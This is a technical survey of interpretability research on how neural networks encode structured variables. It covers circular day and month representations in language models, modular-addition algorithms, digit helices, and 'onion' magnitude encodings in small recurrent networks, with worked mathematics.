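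Engels and colleagues also ask when a two-dimensional feature is more than two one-dimensional features side by side. A feature is reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into parts that vary independently, as latitude and longitude might, or into parts that are never active together. A full unit circle is irreducible because, however the axes are rotated, the second coordinate must be $\pm\sqrt{1-a^2}$ when the first is $a$. It is less clear whether seven separate points on a circle are reducible, so Engels and colleagues score how reducible a feature is.

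The computation a later layer needs to perform on a circular encoding of the days of the week depends more on the task than on the label. A linear classifier can identify the day, but finding the day five days later by moving around the circle requires combining two angles, one for the starting day and one for the five-day shift.

### Adding angles by multiplication

Count Monday as 0, so Thursday is 3. Five days after Thursday is $3 + 5 = 8$, which wraps around to 1, or Tuesday. On a circle the wrapping happens by itself, because a full turn leads back to the start. If the day has angle $\alpha$ and the number of days to add has angle $\beta$, the coordinates of the answer are

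$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$$

$$\sin(\alpha+\beta) = \sin\alpha\cos\beta + \cos\alpha\sin\beta$$

Thursday is at $(-0.90,\ 0.43)$ and five days is at $(-0.22,\ -0.97)$. The formulas give $(0.62,\ 0.78)$, which is Tuesday's position. The output layer can then score each day $c$ with a weighted sum of the two results. If $\gamma = \alpha + \beta$ and day $c$ has angle $\theta_c$, the score is

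$$\cos\gamma\cos\theta_c + \sin\gamma\sin\theta_c = \cos(\gamma - \theta_c)$$

and the correct day scores highest.

The four products are the only part a linear reader cannot compute. If every combination of day and offset is equally common, $\cos(\alpha+\beta)$ is uncorrelated with each of the four input coordinates, so the best linear regression on them has an $R^2$ of zero.

The MLPs in Llama models can form such products exactly. They are gated, which means that each neuron computes two weighted sums, passes one through a smooth version of the ReLU called SiLU, and multiplies the results. Since $\mathrm{SiLU}(x) - \mathrm{SiLU}(-x) = x$, two neurons are enough to multiply any two readable coordinates $x$ and $y$:

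$$\mathrm{SiLU}(x)\cdot y + \mathrm{SiLU}(-x)\cdot(-y) = xy$$

Eight neurons are therefore enough to compute the four products. Normalisation does not change the angle of the result, because multiplying the state by $\lambda$ multiplies every product by $\lambda^2$.

There is also a way to start with addition. The sum of the two points on the circle is

$$2\cos\!\big(\tfrac{\alpha-\beta}{2}\big)\cdot\Big(\cos\tfrac{\alpha+\beta}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{\alpha+\beta}{2}\Big)$$

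which points along half the required angle, up to a reversal of direction. A later nonlinear step has to double the angle. The method works badly when the two points are nearly opposite, because their sum almost vanishes. Researchers call the multiplying version the "clock" algorithm and the adding version the "pizza" algorithm.

Small transformers trained only on modular addition learn both the clock and pizza algorithms. In 2023, Nanda and co-authors analyzed a one-block transformer that added numbers modulo 113. It placed the numbers on circles of several frequencies and used the clock algorithm, which they confirmed by removing individual frequencies from its computation. Zhong and co-authors then found networks that used the pizza algorithm. In a one-block network, only the attention heads and the MLP could have combined the angles, so the frozen reader of the circular encoding is known.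 Networks can read a circular encoding with two quite different algorithms, so the shape of an encoding doesn't determine how a network reads it.

### Days and months in language models

Engels and colleagues looked for circles in models trained on ordinary text. They grouped the directions that sparse autoencoders had learned and scored each group for irreducibility. In GPT-2, the groups for days of the week, months, and years of the twentieth century ranked 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000. In Mistral 7B, they inspected about 2,000 groups by hand and found days and months again, but no other clear cases.

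To test whether models use these circles, researchers asked them questions such as what day is two days from Monday. Llama 3 8B answered 29 of 49 weekday questions and 143 of 144 month questions correctly, and Mistral 7B answered 31 and 125. GPT-2 got only 8 and 10 right although it has the circles too, so having a circular encoding does not guarantee that a model can calculate with it.

For the intervention, they trained a linear probe $P$ to map the top five principal components of the hidden state (the directions in which it varies most, extracted by a matrix $W$) onto a unit circle of days. They then computed where a different day $\alpha'$ would lie and wrote that point into the state, with everything outside the plane set to its average $\bar h$ over the prompts:

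$$h' = \bar h + W^{\top}P^{+}\big(\mathrm{circle}(\alpha') - P W \bar h\big)$$

where $P^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $P$. They measured how far the model's preference moved from the original answer to the one that fits the new day, over 294 swaps for weekdays and 1,584 for months. In early layers the circle did almost as well as replacing the whole state. It usually did better than replacing the top five principal components, but that baseline left the rest of the state intact, including any second copy of the day, while the circle intervention erased it. The comparison with the whole state is the fairer one.

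The plane found by the sparse autoencoder worked nearly as well as one fitted to the task. At layer 8 of Mistral, it moved the difference in scores to $-2.01$, compared with $-2.58$ for the fitted plane. It also worked better at layer 6, where it still gave $-2.32$, while the plane fitted at layer 8 gave $0.029$, which is practically no effect.

Engels and colleagues then placed the state at many points inside and outside the circle and recorded which answer scored highest. They concluded that Mistral encodes the day in the angle. But a later layer that only identifies the day would produce much the same picture. If it scores each day with one weighted sum, the highest-scoring day depends on direction from the centre and not on distance, so the plane divides into seven wedges. The wedges can't show whether a later layer uses the angle as a quantity it can add to.

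Attention copies the day to the last token at layers 15 to 17, and the answer appears there around layers 20 to 25. The outputs of the ten most influential attention heads showed almost no trace of the answer before layer 25, so the MLPs must compute it. Engels and colleagues didn't determine which neurons are involved or whether those neurons add angles.

### Neurons that add in base ten

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) located the relevant neurons in a related model, Llama 3.1 8B. To find the month six months after August, the model adds $6 + 8 = 14$ as it would for any two numbers, and later layers turn 14 into February. The neurons do not rotate the day or month around its circle.

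The first evidence came from distributed alignment search, which trains a rotation to locate a variable. At the last token, swapping 8 or 16 dimensions of the state just before the MLP of layer 18 transferred the starting month, day or hour with over 95% accuracy. Immediately after that MLP, accuracy for the starting month fell by about 80 points, while the answer could be transferred with 100% accuracy. The same happened when the model added plain numbers. Circular probes recovered the circle of months or days at the token that names the month or day, but not at the last token until layers 22 to 25, after the model had already combined the inputs.

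The researchers then swapped states between tasks. When they patched the state from "6+8=" into a question about months, the expected answer was February, since 14 wraps around to the second month. Such swaps gave the expected answer at least 40% of the time for months, weekdays and hours, and for months they did so about as often as the unmodified model answers correctly. The researchers also patched states from month questions into sums. The state from the August question made the model answer 14 or 114. Over 60% of the swaps from month questions gave the expected sum, counting answers that were 100 too high, and none made the model name a month. Sums of 3 and 15 produced different numbers, although both correspond to March, so the state held the sum before it was wrapped around to a month.

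Linear probes did find circles in this calculation, but with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 rather than those of a calendar. For each period $T$, they recovered the sine and cosine of $2\pi n/T$ from the state, where $n$ is the sum. Each circle gives $n$ up to multiples of its period. The circle of period 100 separates all numbers below 100, but barely separates neighbours. If the output scores each candidate by the cosine of its angular distance from the correct number, the correct number gets 1 on this circle and its neighbour gets 0.998. On the circles of period 10, 5 and 2, the neighbour gets 0.81, 0.31 and $-1$. Adding the scores from these four circles gives the correct number 4 and its neighbour about 1.1.

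A set of 28 neurons in the layer 18 MLP, about 0.2% of the total, reads the two inputs. Each neuron writes almost entirely into the plane of one period, and its activity repeats with that period. For example, one neuron's gate responds when the starting hour is a multiple of five, and its second weighted sum responds when the number of hours to add leaves a remainder of 1 after division by five. A weighted sum can rise and fall like this only if the state encodes the number with a component that repeats. On the calendar and clock tasks, about 17 of the 28 neurons read one input with the gate and the other with the second sum. In the rest, the gate and the second sum each combine both inputs.

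| What was left of the layer 18 MLP | Accuracy on addition |
|---|---|
| All neurons | 95% |
| All except the 28 | 24% |
| Only the 28 | 86% |

Removing just the two neurons with period 2 moved probability from the correct answer to its odd or even neighbours, as expected from the cosine scores.

So the repeating encoding of the inputs passes the frozen version of the criterion, and the specific neurons that read it have been identified. It is less clear what reads the sum. Feucht and colleagues didn't analyse how later layers turn 14 into February. When they steered the sum directly along their probes' directions, they had to enlarge the circles tenfold to change the answer, which they take as a sign that these features alone may not fully control what follows.

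The result also changes how to read the earlier weekday interventions by Engels and colleagues, which would succeed whether the later layers rotated the circle or only used it to look up a number. A component at the token "August" only has to recognise the month and supply 8, and a linear reader can do that from a circle or from any other arrangement that gives each month a distinct direction. The two studies don't contradict each other, because they used different models.

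### Helices and digits

Feucht and colleagues built on earlier claims about how models store plain numbers. In 2025, Kantamneni and Tegmark proposed a helix, which combines a direction along which the number grows with several circles:

$$h(n) \approx c + v\,n + \sum_{T}\Big(p_T\cos\tfrac{2\pi n}{T} + q_T\sin\tfrac{2\pi n}{T}\Big)$$

The vectors $v$, $p_T$ and $q_T$ are directions in the hidden state, and $c$ is a constant. The researchers patched fitted helices into three mid-sized language models, examined individual neurons, and concluded that the models add numbers by rotating the helices, much as the clock algorithm does. Feucht and colleagues judged that this work concentrated on the geometry and didn't demonstrate how the model computes with it. The 28 neurons they studied show how one model does this.

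Levy and Geva, also in 2025, argued from probes and interventions that language models store each decimal digit on a circle of its own. They noticed that models' errors on numerical tasks tend to be spread across the digits instead of clustering around the right value. The two proposals are closer than they sound. For the units digit they are the same, since a circle of period 10 gives exactly the last digit. The difference lies in the tens. If $t$ is the tens digit and $u$ the units digit, the angles are

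$$\text{digit circle: } 2\pi\,\frac{t}{10} \qquad\qquad \text{circle of period 100: } 2\pi\left(\frac{t}{10} + \frac{u}{100}\right)$$

and they never differ by more than 32.4 degrees. A probe could easily mistake one for the other. The useful test is at a boundary. On the circle of period 100, 39 lies 3.6 degrees from 40 and 32.4 degrees from 30. On the tens-digit circle, 39 coincides with 30 and lies 36 degrees from 40.

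When a later layer adds two angles on the circle of period 100, it carries the one automatically, because the units contribute their share of the angle. A layer that adds the digits separately needs a carry variable that records whether the units sum to ten or more. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) note in *Parasite Features* that rotations had failed to find such a variable in Llama 3.1 8B, which gets over 99% of two-digit sums right. A slightly more flexible map did find one, but the model doesn't seem to use it. This is what we would expect if the model adds angles, and it is consistent with the neurons that Feucht and colleagues reported. The evidence isn't decisive, because the model could instead represent the carry nonlinearly.

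### Is there anything between Monday and Tuesday?

If the weekday circle is a continuous quantity, a point halfway between Monday and Tuesday should have a meaning. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) moved the model's state through such intermediate points. They averaged the states for each answer at layer 28 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They then compared moving from one answer to another along the curve with moving in a straight line, using 50 steps per route, for weekdays, months, letters and ages.

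One measurement was how well distance in the hidden state tracks distance between the model's normal output probabilities. The other was how much the outputs during steering differed from normal ones, where lower is better.

| | Distance correlation, along the curve | Distance correlation, straight line | Departure from normal outputs, along the curve | Departure from normal outputs, straight line |
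|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

Probability moved smoothly from one day to the next along the curve, but jumped between non-adjacent days on the straight route. A flat circle read by cosine scores wouldn't produce these jumps, because a straight line from Tuesday to Friday would still pass through the directions of Wednesday and then Thursday. The jumps suggest that the curve bends through more than the two dimensions in which researchers usually draw it.

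Wurgaft and colleagues also worked backwards, choosing a smooth path through output probabilities and searching for hidden states that would produce it. For weekdays, the hidden states they found matched the fitted curve with an $R^2$ of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for the straight line. The last few layers together therefore respond to position along the curve, but the study didn't identify which components do so.

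These layers are also very close to the output, where almost any change in the state changes the word scores proportionally. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, steered the same model much earlier, at layer 2. As they moved around the curve at constant speed, the output changed in steps, very little near each weekday and rapidly in between. They also measured how strongly a small change at layer 2 affects the state at layer 28, for points all over the plane. Sensitivity was low in seven regions, one for each day, which ran outwards from the ring like spokes. The steps also appeared on the prompts of Wurgaft and colleagues, and the sevenfold pattern appeared in Mistral 7B and GPT-2 XL.

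Part of the pattern comes from the seven weekday words in the vocabulary. When the researchers excluded those words from the output, the pattern shrank but didn't disappear. Low sensitivity is also an uncertain sign that a model's activations normally fall in a region. The other experiments give more direct evidence.

Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" moved the representation towards Sunday and "very late" moved it towards Tuesday. Gupta and colleagues reproduced the shift with clock times, but it was at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases about the weather caused shifts of about the same size. They then gave the model prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and steered the weekday representation up to halfway towards the next day. This changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. Equally large pushes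 outside the ring, along the direction in which early and late prompts differ, made the predicted hour 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later.

The angle around the ring shifts slightly but systematically with the time of day, so a sensitive probe could extract some information about the time from it. The remaining frozen layers appear not to use this shift and instead read the time from another direction. If everything a probe can decode counted as encoded, the ring would count as encoding the time continuously, but the behavior of the frozen layers does not support that.

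When a prompt leaves the choice between two days open, the state doesn't fall between them on the circle. In prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", the state kept the direction of one of the two days and moved towards the centre as the choice became more even. At an even split, its distance from the centre was 21 to 27% smaller than when the prompt indicated only one day. In 49,678 excerpts of web text ending in a weekday, the states formed seven clusters after the researchers subtracted a shift that the preceding text caused in all seven days. Without this subtraction, the states seemed to spread between the days, and most of that spread came from the shift.

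In this model, the readable variable is the day of the week, and distance from the centre may encode confidence. As Gupta and colleagues acknowledge, days are discrete, so a continuous quantity such as colour might give a different result.

### Comparing two curves to break a line

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee et al., 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts when to start a new line in text with a fixed line width. The model represents both the number of characters so far in the line and the line width on curves in its hidden state, and attention heads compare the two to detect that the end of the line is near.

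The bilinear form of the attention score explains why a curve helps. Let $k$ be the count and $w$ the width. If the model stored both along straight lines, then for any fixed width the score would rise or fall steadily with the count, and no choice of weights could make it peak when a particular number of characters remained. Now put both on a circle of period $T$. The matrices $Q$ and $K$ can rotate one relative to the other, so that the score becomes

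$$s = \cos\frac{2\pi(w - k - \delta)}{T}$$

The score is largest when $\delta$ characters remain. With a period of $T = 150$ and $\delta = 5$, the score on a line of width 80 peaks at a count of 75. Counts that differ by a full period would get the same score, so either the curve must not close on itself within the range of counts that matters, or the model needs more than one frequency.

In this case researchers have identified the part of the network that reads the encoding, and its operation depends on the curvature. A probe that extracted $k$ as a single number would not show why the model stores it in this form. It also makes sense that the Jacobian lens failed to find line width in Claude Sonnet 4.5 while the model was writing text of that width, because a format suited to comparison by attention heads need not point towards any number word.

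### The claim about pretrained language models

Geiger and colleagues wrote in their 2025 paper on computational explanation that there was no known example of a nonlinear representation realising a causal variable in a pretrained large language model. They classed the weekday circles as multi-dimensional linear features. Since then, Sutter and colleagues have cited work by Engels, Wurgaft, Feucht, Bhalla and others as growing evidence that models may use representations that the linear representation hypothesis does not cover.

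That evidence doesn't overturn the claim as Geiger and colleagues meant it. They call a variable linear if a linear map can isolate it, whatever its shape inside the resulting subspace. Feucht and colleagues transferred months, offsets and answers with near-perfect accuracy by swapping subspaces found with a rotation. Engels and colleagues also intervened on a linear plane. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted a curve, but it lies in 64 dimensions that they extracted linearly, and at layer 2 the positions between weekdays seem to have no meaning of their own. Bhalla and co-authors ask whether sparse autoencoders recover curved representations, but the answer would not identify which parts of the network use them.

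The claim looks much weaker if "linear" means that a weighted sum returns the variable's value. No weighted sum of the state is proportional to an hour's remainder after division by five, yet identified neurons in Llama 3.1 8B respond to that remainder. Character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku are similar, because attention heads depend on the bend in the curve that encodes them. Both encodings pass the test of readability by later layers, using the network's trained weights.

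A counterexample in the stricter sense would need two variables in the same subspace that no linear map can separate. The ring does not qualify if its angle carries no information, because swapping the whole plane then transfers "yes" or "no" without error, so a rotation can isolate that variable. If the angle held a second variable, swapping the plane would move both, and only a nonlinear map could change the radius and keep the angle. None of these studies found such an arrangement in a pretrained language model. The example that Geiger and colleagues call patently nonlinear comes from small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences, which store several items along the same directions at different magnitudes.

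## Onion encodings in recurrent networks

In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024), Csordás, Potts and colleagues trained GRUs to repeat lists of tokens and studied how a single hidden state could hold a whole list. In their largest networks, each position in the list had its own subspace. In the smallest, a token had the same direction at every position, and its magnitude encoded the position. The researchers call this an onion representation, because the network has to strip off the first token before it can read the second. They present it as a counterexample to the strong reading of the linear representation hypothesis.

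### The repeat task

Each list contains one to nine tokens drawn at random from 30 symbols. A marker follows the list, and the network then has to output the same tokens in the same order. It receives each output as its next input, as a language model does when generating text. A GRU keeps only one state vector, so any information it has about the list must be in that vector when the list ends.

Csordás and colleagues trained five networks at each of six sizes, from 48 to 1,024 units, on a million lists and tested them on 5,000 lists that did not occur in training. Even the 48-unit networks repeated 95% of the test lists without a mistake. There are only 27,000 possible lists of three tokens and far fewer shorter ones, so the training data must have included nearly all of them, and almost every test list must have at least four tokens. A list counts as correct only if every token is right,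 so a decoder that read the first two tokens perfectly and guessed the rest would score close to zero.

### Looking for a subspace per position

The researchers first hypothesized that each position has its own subspace, as the linear representation hypothesis would suggest. Suppose the base list is X d Y c and the source list is b 4 a 1. If positions 1 and 3 have their own subspaces, copying those two from the source's state into the base's should make the network output b d a c. To find the subspaces, they trained a rotation, as in distributed alignment search, and also learned which rotated coordinates belong to which position. The allocation had to be flexible because a network might use more coordinates for the first token, which every list has, than for the ninth.

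The second hypothesis was that the network stores overlapping pairs, such as "b d", "d a" and "a c". After outputting "d" and receiving it back as input, the network could find the pair that starts with "d" and output its second token. Lists with repeated tokens would need an additional mechanism. The third hypothesis was the onion encoding.

| Units | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
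| Network repeats the list | 0.95 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| One-token subspaces | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Two-token subspaces | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Onion intervention | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

Networks with 512 or more units have a subspace for each position, and those with 256 seem to store pairs. At 48 and 64 units, both kinds of subspace swap fail. The one-token test is the hardest of the three interventions because it changes about half of the positions at once, while the pair and onion tests each change a single token. The pair and onion tests are therefore easier to compare with each other, and at 64 units they score 0.01 and 0.87 respectively.

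The swaps could have failed because the search for subspaces is too weak for small networks. To check this, Csordás and colleagues trained another set of GRUs that received a blank token at each step of the repeat phase instead of their own output. At 64 units, these networks repeated the lists perfectly and the two-token swap worked 95% of the time. So the search can find subspaces in a 64-unit state when they exist.

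### Gates that close slowly

The idea for the onion encoding came from looking at the GRU's update gate $z_t$, which sets how much of each coordinate the network replaces at token $t$. In the 1,024-unit network, the gates for individual coordinates close abruptly at different positions, so different groups of coordinates end up storing different tokens. In the 64-unit network, all the gates close together and gradually.

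Gradual closing gives each token its own scale. Leave aside the fact that the candidate state depends on the old state, and treat it as simply the vector of the current token. Token $j$ then enters the state with weight $z_j$, and every later step $t$ multiplies what is already there by $1 - z_t$. When a list of length $L$ ends, token $j$ has the scale

$$s_j = z_j \prod_{t=j+1}^{L} (1 - z_t)$$

With gates of 1, 0.091 and 0.009, three tokens end up at scales of about 0.90, 0.09 and 0.009, each a tenth of the one before. If the gates stayed at 0.5, the scales would be 0.125, 0.25 and 0.5, with the latest token the largest. That would suit a network that has to output the list backwards, but to repeat it forwards, the network has to close its gates progressively as it reads the tokens.

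To test the hypothesis on the trained networks, Csordás and colleagues replaced one token in the state by adding a scaled difference between two vectors:

$$h' = h + s_j \odot \big(E[\text{new}] - E[\text{old}]\big), \qquad s_j = g\,\gamma^{\,j} + \beta j + c$$

For this intervention, the researchers learned $E$, which contains one vector per symbol, the same at every position. The scale $s_j$ depends on the position $j$ and mostly decays exponentially. The parameters $g$, $\gamma$, $\beta$ and $c$ have a separate value for each coordinate of the state. The frozen GRU then decodes $h'$, and the intervention succeeds if the output is the original list with only the targeted token changed. At 64 units, it succeeded 87% of the time. When the researchers fixed $\gamma$ and $\beta$ at 1, so that the scale changed by an equal step per position instead of decaying, accuracy fell to 21%.

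This isn't quite the usual interchange intervention, because nothing comes from a second input's hidden state. The new token's vector comes from the learned table $E$. Csordás and colleagues show that the two are equivalent if one accepts the onion's own alignment map, which turns the state into a list of token vectors and a remainder. A decoder first guesses the tokens $\hat\imath_1, \dots, \hat\imath_L$, and the map is

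$$\phi(h) = \Big(E[\hat\imath_1], \dots, E[\hat\imath_L],\ h - \sum_{j} s_j \odot E[\hat\imath_j]\Big)$$

To invert the map, one multiplies each token vector by its scale and adds everything up again, which gives back the original state even if the decoder guessed wrong. But after a wrong guess, the map lists a token that the state doesn't hold at that position, and swapping that token doesn't make the intended change. The decoder that Csordás and colleagues trained guesses about 98% of lists correctly.

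### Peeling three tokens

Suppose the symbols a, b and c each have their own coordinate, and the scales are 1, 0.1 and 0.01. The list c, a, c gives the state $(0.1,\ 0,\ 1.01)$. Both copies of c are added to the same coordinate, which no longer shows that it holds two tokens. The output layer scores each symbol by its coordinate and picks the symbol with the highest score.

| Step | State | Output | The network then removes |
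|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.1, 0, 1.01) | c | 1 from the coordinate of c |
| 2 | (0.1, 0, 0.01) | a | 0.1 from the coordinate of a |
| 3 | (0, 0, 0.01) | c | 0.01 from the coordinate of c |

Feedback identifies the symbol to remove, but the amount to remove depends on the network's position in the list. Csordás and colleagues built a toy network that tracks this position with one extra number, the current scale. The scale starts at 1 and is multiplied by $\gamma = 0.4$ with every input token. When the repeat phase begins, it switches to −1 and shrinks in the same way, so the operation that added each token now subtracts it. They trained only the symbol vectors and the output layer, and all five runs repeated every list correctly.

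The factor has to be below 0.5 if lists can be long. After a token at scale 1, the remaining tokens could all be the same symbol, and together they would add up to at most

$$\gamma + \gamma^2 + \gamma^3 + \dots = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

which is 0.67 for $\gamma = 0.4$. With $\gamma = 0.6$, the list a, b, b, b would give a coordinate of 1 for a and about 1.18 for b, and the network would start with the wrong symbol.

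A linear reader can't reliably read the second token of an onion-encoded list, even when the list has only two tokens drawn from two symbols, a and b. With scales 1 and 0.1, the coordinate of a is 1.1 for the list aa, 1.0 for ab, 0.1 for ba and 0 for bb. The coordinate of b is always 1.1 minus that, so it adds no information. The first token is easy to read, because the coordinate of a is at least 1 if the list starts with a and at most 0.1 if it doesn't. But as that coordinate rises from 0 to 1.1, the second token alternates between b, a, b and a. A single threshold therefore gets at most three of the four lists right, and the best logistic reader extracts only about 0.007 of the second token's 1 bit of information.

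If the reader also receives the first token, it can subtract that token's contribution and recover the second token completely from what remains. Subtraction is linear. The only step a linear reader cannot perform is choosing the largest symbol, which this network does at its output.

### Why the intervention is not proof by itself

The onion intervention also succeeded 94% of the time on networks with 1,024 units, where each position has its own subspace. Csordás and colleagues attribute this to the intervention's separate decay rate for each coordinate. All the networks start with open gates and close them in order, so a mixture of fast-decaying and slow-decaying coordinates can imitate gates that close one after another. Among the networks without feedback, the intervention's accuracy was 41% at 64 units but 98% at 1,024. A success rate of 87% at 64 units therefore doesn't show that the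 tokens share their directions.

The case for the onion in small networks also depends on other evidence. The subspace swaps fail there, although they work on a network of the same size without feedback, and the gates of the 64-unit network close at the same time. An intervention that forced all coordinates to share one decay rate would be stricter, because it could not imitate separate subspaces. But it might miss a real onion whose coordinates decay at different rates, so a failure would be hard to interpret.

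### Which readers can decode an onion

Csordás and colleagues also trained new decoders to recover the list from the final state, keeping the network that produced the state fixed. The table gives the results for 64 units. As in the worked example, the onion probe uses a small MLP to pick the most likely token, subtracts that token's vector at the appropriate scale, and repeats.

| New decoder | Network trained with feedback | Network trained without feedback |
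|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.01 | 0.89 |
| MLP probe | 0.04 | 0.95 |
| GRU without feedback | 0.25 | 0.98 |
| GRU with feedback | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Onion probe | 0.97 | 0.96 |

Under the narrow definitions of "downstream", most of the list fails the test. The output layer is linear up to the softmax, so whatever its weights, it can do no better than a linear probe, which recovers 1% of lists. It can decode only the token with the largest scale, then the next one after each removal. Even a GRU that runs for as many steps as the list requires reaches only 25% without feedback. The whole list passes only if "downstream" includes the network's later steps and the tokens it outputs along the way.

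With that wide definition, the encoding passes the frozen version too, because the trained GRU repeats 97% of lists. A long reader can usually pass by computing the variable itself, but this one can't, because the tokens are random and, once the list has ended, the GRU has information about them only in its state. The later steps can only unpack what the state already contains. However, a network with a separate subspace for each position passes just as easily, so passing does not identify the format. The failures of the shorter readers distinguish an onion from separate subspaces.

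Csordás and colleagues write that a decoder without feedback cannot decode an onion, but their own onion probe shows that this claim is too strong. The probe receives only the final state and makes all its choices internally, so it amounts to a feed-forward network with one stage per token. Decoding requires a firm choice followed by a subtraction for each onion layer. The plain MLP probe has too few stages to do this, and the GRU makes its firm choice only at the output. A deeper network might decode one onion layer per block without feeding its outputs back in.

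Csordás and colleagues attribute onion encodings to limited space in the hidden state. Nine positions and 30 symbols make 270 combinations (they count 300), which a linear encoding would have to keep apart in 64 dimensions, while an onion encoding needs only 30 directions. Limited space can't be the whole explanation, since the 64-unit networks without feedback repeated every list, and a linear probe could read 89% of lists from their states. It probably mattered more at 48 units, where the networks without feedback did poorly and the onion networks still reached 95%.

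The 64-unit results also support the idea behind the criterion. Two sets of networks had the same size and task, and differed only in whether they received their own output as input. The networks that received it could peel, and they learned an encoding that requires peeling, while the others learned one that a linear probe can mostly read. Training seems to have matched each encoding to what the network could decode.

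### In order only, and only so many layers

An onion encoding works well for reading a list in order. To output the fifth token, a network would first have to remove four others, so the encoding would be useless for a memory that must be read in any order. Csordás and colleagues therefore doubt that it can be a general way to store information, and they say it is unclear whether more complex tasks would produce it.

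An early mistake also causes later ones. If the network in the worked example outputs b at the first step, it subtracts 1 from the wrong coordinate and the state becomes $(0.1,\ -1,\ 1.01)$. The c coordinate remains the largest for both remaining steps, so the network outputs b, c, c and never outputs a.

Numerical precision limits the number of layers. The 16-bit format bf16, which Csordás and colleagues tried, keeps eight significant binary digits. Just above 1, the values it can represent are 1/128 apart, so adding anything smaller than 1/256 to a coordinate of 1 changes nothing. With a factor of 0.1, a third token at scale 0.01 is barely large enough to change the coordinate, and a fourth at 0.001 is too small. With a factor of 0.4, only the first seven tokens are large enough. Nine tokens would need a factor above 0.5, but then the smaller tokens can add up to more than the largest.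 One bf16 coordinate can therefore hold only about as many tokens as the lists in the experiment contain, at least when many of the tokens are the same symbol.

The networks learned onions easily even in low-precision bf16. Csordás and colleagues suggest that several coordinates carry the same information and so act as an ensemble. They don't know how many tokens an onion can hold.

### Magnitude encodings in other networks

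Csordás and colleagues suspect that onions also occur in LSTMs (another gated recurrent network), transformers and state-space models (newer recurrent networks for long texts), but they did not test any of these. They argue that large language models must fit an enormous number of features into a relatively small residual stream, so they could also face pressure to compress. No later study seems to have confirmed that onions occur in these models. Lee and colleagues list an onion only for these GRUs in their table of studies that support or contradict the linear representation hypothesis.

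The closest later evidence also comes from recurrent networks. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, trained GRUs and LSTMs with 256 units to copy or reverse lists of six tokens from 20 symbols. They then trained one linear probe per position on the final state. Rearranged by the order in which the network has to output the tokens, their accuracies (in per cent) are:

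| Network and task | First output | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth | Last output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU, copying | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.1 | 94.3 | 95.0 |
| GRU, reversing | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.4 | 91.5 | 85.8 | 58.7 |
| LSTM, copying | 100.0 | 97.8 | 91.1 | 86.7 | 85.1 | 96.2 |
| LSTM, reversing | 100.0 | 98.9 | 87.1 | 75.4 | 70.6 | 65.9 |

Tokens that the network needs later are mostly harder for probes to read, as one would expect if tokens stored at larger magnitudes obscured them. Older recurrent networks without gates showed no such decline, with probe accuracy of at least 99.8% at every position. But nobody measured the scales in these networks. A probe trained for only five epochs, as these were, could also fail to read a token that has its own direction but a small magnitude.

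Zhang and McCoy also replaced the final state with an approximation, a sum of fixed vectors, one for each token-position pair in the list. From this approximation, the frozen GRU decoders repeated or reversed at least 99.9% of lists. Zhang and McCoy take this as a sign that their formalism, the tensor product representation, also covers onions. In an exact onion, the fixed vector for a token at position $j$ is the token's own vector multiplied by $s_j$, so the network writes an onion as a sum, and the nonlinearity appears only when it reads the tokens back.

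Transformers have less need for an onion encoding, because they keep a separate state for every token and attention can read any of them. A single state may still have to summarise several words. Zhang and McCoy tested this case with short sentences such as "the carpenter will see the magician". Linear probes on the sentence vectors of three transformer embedding models identified the subject, the verb and the object with at least 96% accuracy, so these words could be decoded without peeling off layers of an onion.

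*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) looked for a magnitude code more directly. Some attention heads respond to how far a token is from the start of the text, and they might express that distance by the size of the vector they write. The size was only weakly related to position, with correlations of at most 0.31. The heads instead wrote position as a smooth curve in two dimensions. Vardhan and Sai Teja found that changing the length of a transformer's hidden states does affect its output, but this concerns a single length for the whole state, whereas an onion encoding stores several items at different scales. Normalisation would not prevent an onion encoding, because it discards the overall length but keeps the relative sizes of the layers.

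Mamba, a state-space model, is more likely to learn an onion encoding because it compresses the text into a recurrent state of fixed size. *Beyond State Capacity* (2026) describes how its gate $\Delta_t$ controls each update. The old state decays by a factor $e^{\Delta_t A}$ and the new input enters with weight $\Delta_t B_t$, so a high $\Delta_t$ nearly resets the state and a low one preserves it. If $\Delta_t$ shrank steadily over a list, earlier tokens would stay large and later ones would enter with smaller weights, as in the small GRUs. However, Mamba computes $\Delta_t$ from the current token's representation alone, whereas a GRU's gate also depends on the old state. A Mamba block could therefore shrink its gate this way only if something else, such as an earlier block, had added position information to each token's representation.

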